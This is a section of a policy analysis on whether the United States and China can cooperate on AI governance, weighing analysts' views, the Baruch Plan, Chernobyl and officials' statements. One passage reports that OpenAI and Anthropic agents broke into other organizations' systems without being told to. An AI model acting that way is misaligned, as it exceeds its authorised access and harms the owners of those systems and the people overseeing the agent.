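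### Does Washington object only to the UN?

Several analysts think the two governments could strike a bargain even though Washington rejects global bodies. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, argues that some measures, such as better security at biological laboratories, must eventually be global, but that the United States and China have to lay the foundation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, who wants agreements that would put "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The idea also has support on the right, where the America First Policy Institute's *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* praises Trump for bringing China into talks to stop dangerous AI development abroad.

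The best evidence for this reading is that the same administration voted against the UN's scientific panel in February 2026 and agreed to an incident channel with Beijing in September. It does not avoid the UN entirely, however. Tanner and colleagues report that it sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to speak at the Geneva dialogue in July.

However, the bargains being offered are narrow. In May, Bessent described a protocol to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The Fudan paper points out that this treats terrorists and criminals as the problem and leaves both states unconstrained. The protocol is also nearly the opposite of pooling, since its purpose is to keep the models in fewer hands. Bessent wanted to build American practices and values into AI and then "roll those out to the world", which the Fudan paper interprets as an attempt to write the rules.

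Robert Wright, in Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, doubts that Trump wants mutual gains. He quotes a book in which Trump writes, "In a great deal you win—not the other side." Wright wrote this in September 2025, before the two governments had agreed on anything about AI in Trump's second term. The later incident channel is a small counterexample to his view.

The reading would be in doubt if Beijing privately offered an equal and checkable limit, such as advance notice of each side's largest training runs, and Washington refused even though no UN body was involved. Trump's 29 September remark about not governing AI with Xi suggests Washington might refuse such an offer, but his officials kept preparing the dialogue.

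### Would China share if it led?

China gives up little by calling for equal access when the United States has more to share. Bessent has made a similar argument. According to the Fudan article, he said China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead.

MacAskill and Moorhouse explain the incentive more generally in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Before anyone has won a race to superintelligence, both countries might sign a binding promise to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it has no reason to sign. If this is right, how confident the leading country is of winning matters more than which country leads. Trump sounds very confident. Superville and Tang quote him in *Trump downplays the need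 to check AI development* (2026) as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

The Fudan paper disputes how large the American lead is. It cites Stanford figures that put the best American model just 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. The same figures show China ahead in patents, publications, robotics and energy infrastructure. The reading can therefore already be tested against what Beijing does where it leads. The evidence so far mostly supports the sceptics. China dominates rare earths and has restricted their export, and it drafted controls on AI technology in 2026 as its models improved. The main evidence against the sceptics is that Chinese companies release open-weight models.

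The leading country in a dangerous technology has offered to share control of it at least once. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, proposed in the Baruch Plan that an international authority own and run all dangerous atomic work. The United States intended to keep its bombs until inspections were in place, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

China could prove the sceptics wrong by publishing the weights of its best models even after taking a clear lead at the frontier, or by letting foreign testers examine its best model before release. More speeches about the common good of humanity would not be enough.

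### Would a serious incident change both positions?

MacAskill worked out his plan in detail in case "some event triggers a sudden and large change in political sentiment". Others expect gradual change. The GCSP commentary argues that states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology, and instead start with practical measures to reduce risk, as they did in civil aviation and nuclear safety.

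Events in 2026 lend a little support to both views. OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems without being told to. By late September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow development, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by KSL. Yet bipartisan talks on a Senate bill stalled. The two governments agreed on an incident channel in September, but they had announced their dialogue in May, before most of these incidents became public. Bessent was then talking about "a step change in the power of one large language model", so a jump in AI capabilities may have influenced Washington more than any accident.

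The Chernobyl disaster suggests how governments might respond to a worse AI incident. Five months after the reactor exploded in April 1986, governments including the Soviet and American ones adopted a convention requiring them to warn each other early of nuclear accidents. That was very fast for a treaty, but it covered only warnings, and no government responded by building reactors jointly with the Soviet Union.

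An incident could also push the two countries apart. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes each country as seeing the other as the problem. If a Chinese open model helped someone black out an American city, Congress would be more likely to demand sanctions than a shared laboratory. An incident that caused deaths or very heavy damage would be evidence against this third reading if both governments still held the same positions a year later.

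### Do official words predict anything?

Trump's remarks on working with China on AI have been inconsistent. Within about ten weeks, he said that guardrails were possible but called the critics "negative forces", agreed to a dialogue with Xi, rejected working with him on governance, and then reportedly wanted joint safety rules. He was also inconsistent about chips. According to the Fudan paper, on the day he left Beijing in May he said that the subject "didn't come up" and then that it "did come up". The paper therefore treats decisions on chips as the most easily verified test of whether either side is sincere about AI talks.

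Governments have acted on their prepared texts more reliably than on their officials' remarks. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected global governance of AI, and American diplomats voted in line with that position over the following months. China proposed WAICO in July 2025 and signed its founding agreement a year later. The clearest exception is the exchange that both governments promised in writing for November 2026, which neither has publicly confirmed.

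Trump's refusal to integrate was unscripted, so on its own it would be a poor guide to American policy. But his January 2025 executive order and NSPM-11, both prepared texts, commit the government to staying ahead of everyone else. If prepared texts keep matching what the two governments do, the claim that official statements predict little will hold only for unscripted comments.
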